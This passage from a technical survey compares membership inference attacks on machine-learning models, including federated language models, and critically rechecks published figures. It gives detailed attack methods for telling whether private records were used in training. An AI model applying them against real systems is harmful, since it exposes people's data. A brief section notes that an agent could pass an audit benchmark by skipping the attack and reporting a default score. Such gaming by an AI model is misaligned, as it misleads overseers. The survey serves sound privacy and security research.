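Averaging participants' models does not hide the shared model, which every participant still receives. Bai and colleagues tested attacks on the average of a group of participants' models instead of on one participant's model. Against the average, the attack by Zhu and colleagues found only 1.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An attack that follows the loss on each record from round to round still found 13.3%, slightly more than it had found against individual models. Averaging therefore hides the direction of one participant's update much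 better than it hides the fact that the shared model has learned a record.

### Fine-tuning language models together

Repeated snapshots are less useful when participants fine-tune a language model that is already well trained. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* that such a model can learn its new task in about one pass over the data, so the attacker has few rounds to compare. They tested seven earlier attacks, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, with 30 participants and a passive server. Against Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, two open-weight models from 2024, the AUCs were between 0.43 and 0.66, and most were close to 0.5.

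Their own attack needs only one round and relies on the link between a layer's gradient and its input. In the one-layer example, every row of the well-fitted shopper's gradient was a multiple of the purchases (1, 1, 0), so anyone who sees the gradient can read off which products the shopper bought. When a participant computes the gradient from several records, each row is a weighted sum of those records' inputs. To test a text, the server computes the numbers that the text would feed into the layer and checks whether some combination of the gradient's rows reproduces them almost exactly. If so, the participant almost certainly trained on that text.

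With 16 texts per upload, this attack had an AUC of 1.0 on two collections of short sentences and between 0.73 and 0.94 on two collections with longer or more variable texts. The check becomes less reliable as the batch grows, because the layer's gradient has too few rows to separate so many inputs. With 512 short texts per upload, the AUC on Qwen2.5-14B was between 0.77 and 0.97, depending on which parameters the participants trained.

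Judging by those last figures, secure aggregation might not be enough here. If each participant takes one training step per round, the average of 30 gradients from 16 texts each equals the gradient of a batch of 480 texts. A server that saw only this average could probably still tell in many cases that someone had trained on a given text, but not who.

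## What does each attacker have to know?

The 2017 attacker sees only a model's outputs but need not know a single member in advance. The 2019 attacker has the whole model and, in the main experiments, a list of half its members. The table sets out what each attacker had in those main experiments:

| | Shokri and colleagues, 2017 | Nasr and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The prediction vector for the record | All the parameters, and so every activation and gradient |
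| The record under test | Complete, with its true label | Complete, with its true label |
| Data from the same population | Enough to train 10 to 100 shadow models | 5,000 to 10,000 non-members |
| Training recipe | The architecture and algorithm, or use of the same commercial service | Not needed, unless the attacker trains shadow models |
| Known members | None | Half of the target's training set |
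| Share of members among tested records | Half | Half |

The 2017 attacker must be able to imitate how the target was trained, and the 2019 attacker must already have much of the target's training data, so neither needs strictly less than the other.

### The record and the model

Both attackers have an exact copy of the record whose membership they want to infer. Neither paper tested an attacker whose copy was incomplete or wrong, although a Texas100 record has 6,170 features and an outsider could easily get some of them wrong.

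Attackers can get the parameters of many models, because developers publish some for download and put others inside phone apps. Cretu and colleagues cite researchers who extracted 245 models from 62,500 Android apps. They also cite Apple's NeuralHash, a model for detecting images of child sexual abuse, which outsiders reverse-engineered shortly after Apple announced the system. A developer cannot take back a model once people have copies, so an attacker can keep it and wait for better attacks.

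### How good must the shadow data be?

Shokri and colleagues tested three kinds of shadow data against Google's 100-class purchase model: real records, records that the attacker found by querying the target, and artificial shoppers that matched only the overall frequency of each product. The last two columns follow from the precision and recall, given equal numbers of members and non-members:

| Shadow data | Precision | Recall | Non-members wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
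|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.935 | 0.994 | 7% | 96% |
| Records made by querying the target | 0.896 | 0.526 | 6% | 73% |
| Records made from product frequencies | 0.795 | 0.991 | 26% | 87% |

Precision and balanced accuracy rank the two kinds of artificial data in opposite orders. The 2017 paper's introduction gives the accuracy of the attack with query-made data as 90%, but that figure is the precision. The attack missed nearly half of the members, and its balanced accuracy was only 6 points above the correctness rule's 67%, which requires no shadow data. Each rare class on which the search failed made up less than 0.6% of the training set, so these classes can account for only a small part of the missed members.

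Surprisingly, an attacker who knew only how popular each of 600 products was, and not which ones people buy together, had a balanced accuracy 20 points above that of the correctness rule.

Shokri and colleagues also added noise to real shadow data, using the check-in records from Bangkok:

| Noise in the shadow data | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.678 | 0.98 | 76% |
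| 10% of features | 0.666 | 0.99 | 75% |
| 20% of features | 0.613 | 1.00 | 68% |

The paper concludes that the attack is robust to wrong assumptions about the data. That is fair for 10% noise, but at 20% the attack was only about 2 points more accurate than the correctness rule, which would score 66% on this model. The amount of noise is also uncertain, because the attacker flips the chosen features in the method section but replaces them with random values in the results section. Random replacement would leave about half of them unchanged.

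### Shadow data from a different dataset

Salem and colleagues went much further and trained the shadow model on an unrelated dataset. The two datasets need not share any classes, because the attack classifier uses only the three largest output probabilities. The shadow model is used only to train the attack classifier on how a model's confidence on members tends to differ from its confidence on non-members, and no longer imitates the target.

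| Target's data | Precision and recall with matching shadow data | Precision and recall with other shadow data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.93 (newsgroup posts) |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.88, 0.86 | 0.93, 0.92 (purchases in 10 classes) |
| Purchase100, trained by Google | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.80, 0.78 (location check-ins) |
| Location check-ins, trained by Google | 0.89, 0.86 | 0.87, 0.82 (Purchase100) |

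The attack transferred between CIFAR-100 and the newsgroup posts. When Salem and colleagues plotted the top three probabilities for both datasets, their members clustered together, and so did their non-members. Handwritten digits and 10-class purchases showed no such clusters, and the attack did not transfer. An attacker would have trouble predicting which dataset will work, because checking requires knowing some members of the target's training set.

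The CIFAR-100 target was also very easy to attack. It correctly classified all of its training images but only 22% of other images, so guessing that every correctly classified image was a training image would have had a balanced accuracy of 89%. When a model overfits this badly, the attack classifier has little to learn from the shadow data except that very high confidence suggests membership.

Salem and colleagues also tested an attack that uses no shadow model and only applies a cut-off to the target model's largest output probability. That probability separated members from non-members with an AUC above 0.8 on several datasets. On most datasets, this attack performed only slightly worse than the shadow-model attacks, mainly in precision.

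Transfer between datasets works because the attack pools many records and learns one general pattern. Attacks that judge each record separately, such as the likelihood-ratio attack, cannot transfer this way because they need to know how models behave on that record. That is why the attacks in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* raised so many false alarms on the class that the shadow data lacked.

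### How closely must the training match?

An attacker with suitable data may still not know how the developer trained the target. Salem and colleagues tested the effect of wrong training settings on Purchase100, where a correctly configured shadow model gave a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.86. Halving the shadow model's hidden units, batch size and regularisation lowered these to 0.86 and 0.83, and doubling them lowered precision and recall to 0.82 and 0.80.

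Using a different kind of shadow model was a bigger problem. Salem and colleagues report poor results when, for example, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) stood in for a neural network. They addressed this by training one shadow model of each likely kind on the same data, then training the attack classifier on all their outputs. This worked about as well as knowing the right kind when the target was a neural network or a logistic regression model, but precision fell from 1.0 to 0.94 when the target was a random forest.

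More recent attacks also weaken when the shadow models differ from the target. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) tested several attacks on graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. The shadow models had a different architecture from the target, used a different training algorithm and trained on 50% of the data instead of 35%. Every attack did worse than it did with matching shadow models.

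Golbari and colleagues measured the effect of each assumption separately. They ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 256 shadow models on CINIC-10, a larger image collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The figures are the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%:

| What the attacker does not know | Members found |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant is missing | 7.59% |
| The training settings | 5.81% |
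| Which candidate images come from the target's population | 3.73% |
| The share of members among the candidates | 5.70% |
| All three | 2.27% |

In the test of mismatched training settings, the attacker trained the shadow models for a quarter as long as the target model, with a learning rate ten times smaller and a stronger penalty on large parameters. Mismatched data weakened the attack more. In the data test, 20,000 of the 50,000 candidate images came from other collections, and the attacker trained the shadow models on the mixture.

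The share of members among the candidates determines how much data this attacker should give each shadow model. The attacker assumed that half of the 80,000 candidates were members, so it trained each shadow model on 40,000 images, but the target had trained on only 25,000. Even with perfect shadow models, false alarms would make up more of the flagged records when members are rare.

In Golbari and colleagues' tests, the candidate images changed along with the attacker's knowledge, so the figures don't isolate the effect of that knowledge. Their own white-box attack, which uses no shadow models, found 3.67% of members in the standard test and 5.19% in the test with an unknown share of members. They suggest that the larger candidate pool may have affected the measurement.

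The losses are much larger than in Salem and colleagues' tests, probably because the two teams measured different things. Salem and colleagues counted all right and wrong guesses on equal numbers of members and non-members, and a slightly inaccurate shadow model can still be good enough for the typical record. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attacker may wrongly flag only one non-member in 10,000, so success depends on estimating the most extreme scores accurately.

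Golbari and colleagues' attack doesn't require the attacker to know the training recipe, but it works best when the attacker has a pool of records that contains the whole training set. They report that it remains competitive when the pool contains only 10% of the training set.

### How many known members does the 2019 attack need?

The attacker knew half of the training set, which was 25,000 images for CIFAR-100, 10,000 shoppers' records for Purchase100 and 5,000 records of hospital stays for Texas100. Cretu and colleagues describe this as an auditor's position. A developer testing a model before release has all of this information, but an outsider rarely would.

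Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker fewer records, using AlexNet as the target:

| Known members | Share of the training set | Known non-members | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 75.1% |
| 15,000 | 30% | 5,000 | 74.8% |
| 15,000 | 30% | 2,000 | 73.7% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 73.2% |

Attack accuracy fell by only about 2 points when the attacker knew 10,000 members instead of 25,000. More than half of that loss came from also knowing fewer non-members. With 15,000 known members, increasing the known non-members from 2,000 to 5,000 added 1.1 points. Another 10,000 members added 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

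This evidence is weaker than it looks. The smallest attacker still knew a fifth of the training set, so the results do not show how well the attack works with 100 or 1,000 known members. Every attacker in the table also did worse than the correctness rule, which would have scored 77.5% with no known members. DenseNet would have been a more useful test, because the gradients gave the attack a clear advantage on it.

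An attacker with no known members can train the attack network on a shadow model instead. Across the five targets Nasr and colleagues tested, attack accuracy was between 3 and 10 percentage points lower this way than with known members. The largest drop was on DenseNet, from 74.3% to 64.2%.

### The same function in a different order

Some of that loss comes from the mismatched order of hidden units, known as *misalignment*. Suppose that a network gives each shopper a score based on three products and has two hidden units:

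| | Target | Shadow model |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | product 1 + product 2 | product 3 |
| Unit 2 | product 3 | product 1 + product 2 |
| Score | 3 × unit 1 − 2 × unit 2 | −2 × unit 1 + 3 × unit 2 |

The two networks give every shopper the same score. For a shopper who bought products 1 and 2, that score is 6, but the activations are (2, 0) in the target and (0, 2) in the shadow model. If an attack classifier has learned from the shadow model that members tend to have a high second activation, it will classify this shopper as a non-member because the second activation in the target is 0.

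The units in a 500-unit layer, the size of the largest in the small CIFAR-10 network that Cretu and colleagues studied, can be arranged in more than 10^1,134 orders without changing the network's predictions. A unit of a common type can also be rescaled without changing the output, for example by doubling all its incoming weights and halving all its outgoing ones.

The previous experiments on this network showed that the random starting weights largely determine which order a network ends up with, so better shadow data doesn't solve the problem. Cretu and colleagues trained a target to recognise smiles using only photographs of older people. Shadow models trained on a mixture with 23% older people were no more misaligned than those trained on older people alone.

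### Putting the units back in order

The attacker re-aligns the units one layer at a time. They score how similar each shadow unit is to each target unit, then use a standard algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

Cretu and colleagues tested several methods, which differ in how they measure similarity and where they start. The table shows how well each one restored an attack that uses only the activations of the second-to-last layer. When the attacker knew members of the target's training set, that attack had an AUC of 0.805.

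| How the attacker orders the shadow model's units | AUC |
|---|---|
| No re-alignment | 0.509 |
| Sort the units of both models by the sum of their incoming weights | 0.511 |
| Match weights, from the input layer up | 0.581 |
| Match the pattern of activations on 500 records, by correlation | 0.639 |
| Match the activations on 500 records, by distance | 0.652 |
| Match weights, from the output layer down | 0.813 |

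Sorting fails, probably because a sum is too crude a description of a unit. When matching starts from the input layer, errors accumulate through every layer before the one under attack. Matching from the output layer starts where both models already have the same order and reaches the attacked layer in one step. No method can be perfect, because some shadow units may have no counterpart in the target.

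Cretu and colleagues compared these remedies with two others. The first is an attack classifier that sums information over all the units in a layer, so their order doesn't matter. It did about as well as re-alignment on Texas100, where the layer had 128 units, but no better than ordinary shadow models on CIFAR-10, where the layer had 500. They think summing over so many units blurs the signal. The second, Leino and Fredrikson's method, keeps the target's early layers and retrains the rest. On CIFAR-10 it had an AUC of 0.708, compared with 0.726 for an ordinary shadow-model attack and 0.805 after re-alignment.

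Misalignment does less harm to an attacker who combines activations with gradients. The next table shows the AUC of such a combined attack:

| Target | Known members | Ordinary shadow models | Re-aligned shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.860 | 0.837 | 0.860 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.689 | 0.679 | 0.686 |
| Texas100 | 0.912 | 0.857 | 0.878 |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) | 0.690 | 0.687 | 0.691 |

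Re-alignment recovered all the lost performance on the small network, but there was little to recover on VGG16 and Tiny ImageNet. It brought no significant gain on Purchase100. The gain on Texas100 could be chance, since results there varied by about 0.05 either way. The re-aligned figures also use the best method for each target, which an attacker could not know beforehand.

The effect was larger on the small CIFAR-10 network when the attacker allowed few false positives. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 12.3% of members with re-aligned shadow models and 7.8% without. Re-alignment needs very little computation and never made an attack worse in these experiments, so a white-box attacker who uses shadow models has no good reason to skip it.

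Shadow-model alignment matters most when a developer releases a model without its last layer, as an image feature extractor. The attacker then cannot compute the loss or its gradient and has only the activations, which are nearly useless if the shadow models are misaligned.

### Computing costs

The 2017 attacker spends most of its computation on training shadow models, and later attacks need even more of them. According to *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025), the strongest attacks train hundreds because they train them without regard to the target model. Such shadow models vary widely in their predictions for the same record, so an attacker needs many to get a reliable estimate. The paper proposes training models to imitate the target's behaviour, which reduces the computation needed.

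If the 2019 attacker already knows some members, it doesn't need to train shadow models. The main difficulty is the size of the gradients. The gradient for a single record has one number for each of the DenseNet target's 25.6 million parameters, so storing the gradients for the 30,000 records that trained the attack network would take about 3 terabytes. An attacker can avoid this by recomputing gradients as needed or by using only the last layers, whose gradients are the most useful for detecting members. Nasr and colleagues used one computer with four graphics cards, each with 12 gigabytes of memory.

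### Can an AI agent run the attack?

Both attacks once required someone who could write and debug the code. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do that work. Each agent received a trained medical prediction model, the patient data and written instructions with pseudocode for four security tests. One was a shadow-model attack that used four random forests as shadow models. The agent had to try this attack on up to 200 members and 200 non-members. It wrote all the code and combined the results of the four tests into a report.

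| Agent | Runs completed correctly | Total cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 25 minutes to go through all six test cases once. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, failed mostly because it stopped before writing its report. In the one failed run that produced numbers, all four test results were acceptable, but the agent combined them wrongly.

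The study shows that agents can turn a description of the attack into working code for less than a dollar a run. It provides much less evidence about whether they can carry out a successful attack. The correct membership score was between 0.965 and 1.000 for all six targets, where 1 means the attack did no better than guessing, so the attack's accuracy was below 52% every time. Eniolade accepted any answer within 0.10 of the correct score, so an agent that skipped the attack and reported a score of 1 would have passed that part of the test.

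The targets were also logistic regression, random forests and a similar method based on decision trees, all small models of a kind that trains in seconds. Eniolade cautions that the task would need changes before it could be used on neural networks. Like an auditor, the agents had the pseudocode, the model and the training records. An outside attacker would still have to find suitable shadow data and work out how the developer trained the target.

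## In experiments, does seeing the parameters beat seeing the outputs?

Access to the parameters cannot leave an attacker worse off, because a white-box attacker can always ignore them and use the outputs. What experiments have to settle is how much the parameters add. Nasr and colleagues measured this on five models, with an attacker who knew half of each training set. One version of their attack saw only the model's outputs, another added the activations of the hidden layers, and a third used gradients:

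| Target | Outputs only (black-box) | With activations | With gradients | Gain from gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% | 0.9 points |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% | 2.1 points |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% | 6.6 points |
| Texas100 | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% | 5.3 points |
| Purchase100 | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% | 5.8 points |

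Using gradients improved attack accuracy on every target, but the gain on AlexNet is hardly distinguishable from noise. Elsewhere, the paper reports a black-box accuracy of 74.6% on the same model, which would reduce the gain to half a percentage point.

The largest gain came on DenseNet, the most accurate of the three image classifiers on new images. ResNet had a similar train-test gap but only 1.7 million parameters, compared with DenseNet's 25.6 million. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the gap is the wrong measure of what a white-box attacker can learn, and that a larger model has more room to memorise its training data. This comparison can't establish that, because it covers only two models and they also differ in architecture. The black-box attack was also 5.5 points more accurate on DenseNet than on ResNet, so some of the extra leakage was visible in the outputs.

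### Two figures for the same black-box attack

The paper's introduction gives a much larger gain for DenseNet, from 54.5% black-box accuracy to 74.3% white-box accuracy, or almost 20 points. The results table has the same white-box figure but a black-box accuracy of 67.7%, so the gain is under 7 points. Nasr and colleagues do not explain why the two black-box figures differ.

The lower figure, 54.5%, cannot be the best a black-box attacker could do, because the correctness rule scores 59% on DenseNet without any training. Nasr and colleagues use the 54.5% to argue that a model which generalises well is fairly safe from black-box attackers and exposed only to white-box ones. That argument already looks weak if the higher figure, 67.7%, is used instead, and later results weakened it further.

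### A stronger black-box opponent

Song and Mittal re-tested three of the five targets. They used the same public DenseNet, and purchase and hospital models with the same layer sizes and nearly the same accuracy as the originals. Their black-box attack was the cut-off on the true label's probability, set separately for each class with the help of a shadow model:

| Target | Gradient attack of 2019 | Black-box network of 2019 | Cut-off for each class | Gain over the best black-box attack |
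|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 67.7% | 73.7% | 0.6 points |
| Texas100 | 68.3% | 63.0% | 67.8% | 0.5 points |
| Purchase100 | 73.4% | 67.6% | 67.1% | 5.8 points |

In the original comparison, the gradient attack had better information than the black-box attack, which also made poor use of the information it had. Using the outputs better closes 6 points of the 6.6-point gap on DenseNet and 4.8 of the 5.3 points on Texas100. The weakness of the 2019 black-box network is clearest on the hospital model, where it scored 63.0%, below the correctness rule's 64.4%. Song and Mittal suggest that networks like this one underperform because of poorly chosen settings, such as the number of hidden layers or the learning rate.

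The re-test did not include AlexNet or ResNet. The AlexNet results don't favor white-box access either, because the correctness rule beats the gradient attack there. For ResNet, these experiments don't show how much of the 2.1-point gain would remain against a stronger output-only attack.

The remaining half-point differences on DenseNet and Texas100 are too small to interpret. The white-box accuracies in the re-test match those of 2019 to the decimal, which suggests that Song and Mittal copied them instead of rerunning the attack. The two attacks may therefore have been tested on different records, and chance alone could produce a half-point difference.

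On the Purchase100 model, by contrast, the gradients did reveal something that neither black-box attack had found in the outputs. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members in the test, the standard error is about 0.3 points, and picking the best of 100 versions of the attack network could have added perhaps another point. The gain of 5.8 points is far larger than either. The black-box network had access to the same known members as the gradient attack, so the extra accuracy did not come from knowing more of the training set.

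The re-test favors white-box access more than it appears to, because the gradient attacker knew half of the training set, while the attacker with cut-offs needed only a shadow model. Compared with the version of the gradient attack that Nasr and colleagues trained on a shadow model, the black-box cut-off attack scores 9.5 points higher on DenseNet and 2.5 points higher on Texas100, but about 1 point lower on Purchase100.

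This second comparison is rough, because re-aligning the shadow models' units would probably help the white-box attacker somewhat.

Song and Mittal also note that white-box and black-box attacks had similar accuracies in a later study by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. Houmansadr had helped design the 2019 attack.

In the re-test, one white-box attack had a small advantage over a well-chosen black-box attack on two of three targets. These results don't set an upper limit on what the parameters can reveal.

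### Adding gradients to an attack that was already strong

A cleaner experiment gives the same attack an extra signal and changes nothing else. "Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" did this in 2021 with the likelihood-ratio attack, which normally uses shadow models to estimate how training on a record changes the target's confidence in it. The paper reran that attack with the gradient norm, and did the same for a simple attack that uses one cut-off for all records.

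Gradient norms raised the AUC of both attacks but brought no improvement over the model's confidence at low false-positive rates. The gain came at higher false-positive rates, because the AUC also counts cut-offs at which the attacker wrongly labels half of the non-members as members.

Golbari and colleagues found the same pattern when the candidate images all came from the target's own population. Thresholding the loss, which a black-box attacker can compute, gave AUCs of 0.59 on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 0.70 on CINIC-10, while thresholding the gradient norm gave 0.61, 0.83 and 0.74. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, neither attack found more than 0.01% of members, which is what guessing would achieve.

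Golbari and colleagues measured a much better AUC of 0.81 for the gradient norm on CIFAR-10 when most non-members came from other image collections. Both tests used the same target models, and the norm requires no shadow models, so the drop from 0.81 to 0.61 must come from the change in candidate images. Much of the higher score reflected differences between the other collections and the model's training images.

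These tests reduce each gradient to its norm, which largely reflects a prediction error that the outputs already reveal. An attack that uses the gradient's direction could still gain more from seeing the parameters.

In *Stolen Memories*, Leino and Fredrikson argued that an attack should support confident accusations. They designed theirs so that the attacker could tune it for high precision, though it would then find fewer members. This is the calibration their title refers to. The attack compares the target's upper layers with retrained versions, and they reported that it outperformed the black-box attacks of the time.

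Those competing attacks did not include the later per-class thresholds. Leino and Fredrikson knew that the learned classifiers of the period were easy to match. Song and Mittal credit them with observing that the correctness rule does about as well as a neural network when the target has a large train-test gap.

There is little independent evidence on their white-box attack. In tests by Cretu and colleagues, it did slightly worse than an ordinary shadow-model attack. Golbari and colleagues wanted to include it in their comparison but could not obtain the code.

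### Rebuilding the parameters from candidate records

The attack that Golbari and colleagues designed, ImpMIA, uses the direction of each gradient as well as its size. It rests on a result about where training ends up. Once a network classifies all its training records correctly and training continues, its parameters θ approach, up to scale, a weighted sum of gradients from the training records:

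θ = Σ λ_i g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of record i's margin (the true class's score minus the highest other score), and the weights λ_i are zero or positive. In theory, only records close to the boundary between two classes get a weight above zero. The proof covers networks in which multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the scores by a fixed power of c. Golbari and colleagues apply the formula to ordinary image classifiers, which do not quite meet this condition.

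A white-box attacker knows θ and can compute g_i for any candidate, so only the weights are unknown. Suppose a model has three parameters, (3, 2, 1), and the attacker has three candidate records (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Margin gradient | Weight needed to rebuild the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| B | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| C | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |

No other weights give (3, 2, 1). A and B appear to have shaped the model, but C does not. A high weight is strong evidence of membership, but a low weight is only weak evidence of non-membership, because C could still be a member that lies far from any boundary.

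For a real network the attack runs as follows:

1. Discard the candidates that the target misclassifies, since most members are classified correctly. On CIFAR-10 this removes between 4% and 25% of candidates.
2. Compute the margin gradient of each remaining image and of its mirror image, which training often uses as well.
3. Split the parameters into blocks of about 150,000 and, in each block, search for the weights whose sum best matches the direction of the target's parameters.
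4. Combine the estimates from all the blocks. A non-member may get a high weight in one block by accident but seldom does so in many.

The black-box opponents were strong ones. They included the likelihood-ratio attack and RMIA, a later refinement of it, each with 256 shadow models. Golbari and colleagues ran the comparison under two sets of conditions. In the favourable one, the attacker knew the training settings, the candidates' source and the share of members. In the unfavourable one, the attacker knew none of these, and 50,000 of the 80,000 candidates came from other collections. These are the shares of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%:

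| Data | Likelihood-ratio attack, favourable | ImpMIA, favourable | Likelihood-ratio attack, unfavourable | ImpMIA, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.28% | 1.48% | 0.55% | 2.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.26% | 9.66% | 7.90% | 14.86% |
| CINIC-10 | 7.59% | 3.67% | 2.27% | 5.32% |

An attacker who knows enough to imitate the target's training does two to four times better with outputs alone than with ImpMIA. When the attacker lacks that knowledge, ImpMIA finds two to five times as many members as output-only attacks. RMIA does not change this conclusion, although under favourable conditions one version of it found slightly more members on CIFAR-100 than the likelihood-ratio attack.

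When the black-box attacker lacked only the training settings, the likelihood-ratio attack still beat ImpMIA on all three datasets (by 2.56% to 1.48% on CIFAR-10, for example). When only the candidate images were mismatched, the two were close, with ImpMIA ahead by 2.14% to 1.94% on CIFAR-10 and slightly behind on the other two datasets. Access to the parameters gave a clear advantage only when the black-box attacker faced several handicaps at once.

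The comparison also favoured ImpMIA in some ways. In both sets of conditions, the candidates included the whole training set, which suits it. When the candidates covered only 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, ImpMIA and the likelihood-ratio attack found similar shares of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% (3.01% and 2.98%), and ImpMIA had a lower AUC (0.75 against 0.80). Golbari and colleagues also chose ImpMIA's settings by training their own target models and picking what worked best under the unfavourable conditions. An outsider who did not know how the target was trained could not easily repeat that step, though the same settings then worked on two other architectures.

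Computing time favours ImpMIA. It took 12 to 16 hours on one high-end graphics card, while training the 256 shadow models took about 48.

The older white-box attacks in the same tests did far worse than either. Even under favourable conditions, the gradient norm attack and an attack that estimates each record's influence on its own loss found at most 0.04% of members at a 0.01% false-positive rate. A new white-box attack can therefore do much better than earlier white-box attacks and still do worse than a good black-box one.

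### Questioning the model with synthetic images

That matters for the results in *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026), which compares its attack only with other white-box attacks. The attack starts from an image of random noise and changes it step by step until it produces nearly the same activations in the target model as the candidate image does. It then gives the resulting image, instead of the candidate, to an existing attack called GLiR, which tests whether a record's gradient looks more like a member's or a non-member's. Taub and colleagues expect this to amplify subtle differences in how the model represents members and non-members.

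The table below sets LeakBoost beside the best of four white-box attacks, one of which was GLiR on the original images. The correctness-rule column is calculated from the targets' accuracies, using the fact that a yes-or-no rule has an AUC equal to its balanced accuracy:

| Target | AUC of LeakBoost | Best AUC of the four | AUC of the correctness rule | Members found at 1% FPR, LeakBoost | Members found at 1% FPR, best of the four |
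|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-4, CIFAR-10 | 0.811 | 0.534 | 0.523 | 11.8% | 1.0% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.885 | 0.578 | 0.570 | 20.2% | 1.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.546 | 0.558 | 0.545 | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.530 | 0.586 | 0.552 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| ViT-4, CIFAR-100 | 0.838 | 0.624 | 0.610 | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.653 | 0.675 | 0.671 | 30.5% | 1.6% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.591 | 0.642 | 0.638 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
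| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.678 | 0.743 | 0.685 | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The improvement is very large on ViT-4, a small transformer, and on AlexNet. There is little or no improvement on DenseNet and ResNet-18, and on four of the eight targets LeakBoost's AUC is lower than the correctness rule's.

The success on ViT-4 is surprising because that model hardly overfitted, correctly classifying 72% of its CIFAR-10 training images and 68% of its test images. If the result holds up, it is the best recent evidence that internal features can reveal membership even when a model's training and test accuracies are close. But the experiment cannot show that white-box access was necessary, because it included no black-box attack.

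A rough comparison on ResNet-18 is discouraging for attacks that use the parameters. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LeakBoost found 0.08% of members on CIFAR-10, slightly fewer than guessing would. In the tests by Golbari and colleagues, the likelihood-ratio attack found 5.28% on the same architecture and dataset at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The two targets had similar training settings, but Taub and colleagues stopped training the LeakBoost target when its accuracy stopped improving, which probably made it harder to attack.

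Taub and colleagues also give the attacker more knowledge than their description suggests. They describe an attacker with the full model and data from the same population, but no training records. However, they chose the number of steps, the learning rate, the layers and one other setting by comparing 72 combinations for each target on 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members. On ViT-4, the signal almost vanished when the search ran for 200 steps instead of 80. An attacker without known members would have to guess these settings.

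Boosting consistently improved GLiR, which uses gradients, but left the other three attacks about as effective as before or made them worse.

### Internal features of diffusion language models

Most language models predict the next word, but a *masked diffusion language model* learns to fill in hidden words. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, Shailesh K (2026) fine-tuned a small one, with 0.6 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 texts from each of six sources, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code. This lowered the model's loss by 2.2 to 2.8 on members and by 1.4 to 2.1 on non-members, so unseen texts from the same source also became much easier to predict.

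For each text, the attack hides 5%, 20%, 35% and then 50% of the words and measures how badly the model fills them in (its loss), averaging over eight random choices at each level. The curve formed by these four losses tends to be lower for members. The attack also measures the model's uncertainty, its hidden activations and its attention, which determines how much each word draws on the others. A classifier built from many small decision trees combines all 46 numbers for a text into a membership score.

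Shailesh K trained the classifier in two ways. In one, the attacker knew some of the target's members. In the other, the attacker knew none and trained the classifier on three shadow models. The means over the six sources, with those for the loss and compression scores calculated from the separate results, were:

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Mean AUC | Members found at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
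| Loss | one score from the outputs | 0.670 | 4.4% |
| Loss relative to how well the text compresses | one score from the outputs | 0.678 | 6.2% |
| SAMA | losses for many chosen maskings, also on the original model | 0.816 | 4.9% |
| 46 features, shadow models | all internal features, no known members | 0.858 | 19.5% |
| 46 features, known members | all internal features and known members | 0.878 | 27.4% |

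Without the known members, AUC fell by only 0.02, much less than it did for the 2019 attack on DenseNet. Part of the reason may be that the shadow data closely matched the target's. Shailesh K describes the shadow data in the abstract as coming from unrelated domains, but in the method section it is a pool of different texts from the same six sources, so the shadow attacker had data from the target's source. The drop was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the share of members found fell from 27% to 20%.

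The black-box baselines were weak in the same way as the 2019 one. Each used a single score, with no classifier trained to interpret it, and none was a likelihood-ratio attack. SAMA is a stronger baseline. Its access is between black-box and white-box, because it needs the model's loss on inputs with any words hidden but does not use the model's internals. On computer code, SAMA had an AUC of 0.795, compared with 0.755 for the shadow-trained classifier and 0.801 for the classifier given known members.

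Most of the white-box attack's signal also came from the model's outputs rather than its internals. Removing the loss curve lowered the mean AUC by 0.130, more than removing any other group of features. When Shailesh K trained the classifier on shadow models using only the four losses and four uncertainty measures, the attack had an AUC of 0.843 and found 19.2% of members at a 1% false positive rate, almost as many as with all 46 features. The 16 attention features alone had an AUC of 0.525, barely better than guessing.

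Those eight numbers depend only on the probabilities that the model assigns to the hidden words, so an attacker could compute the numbers without seeing the parameters if a service returned these probabilities for any masking.

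## Should the parameters help in theory?

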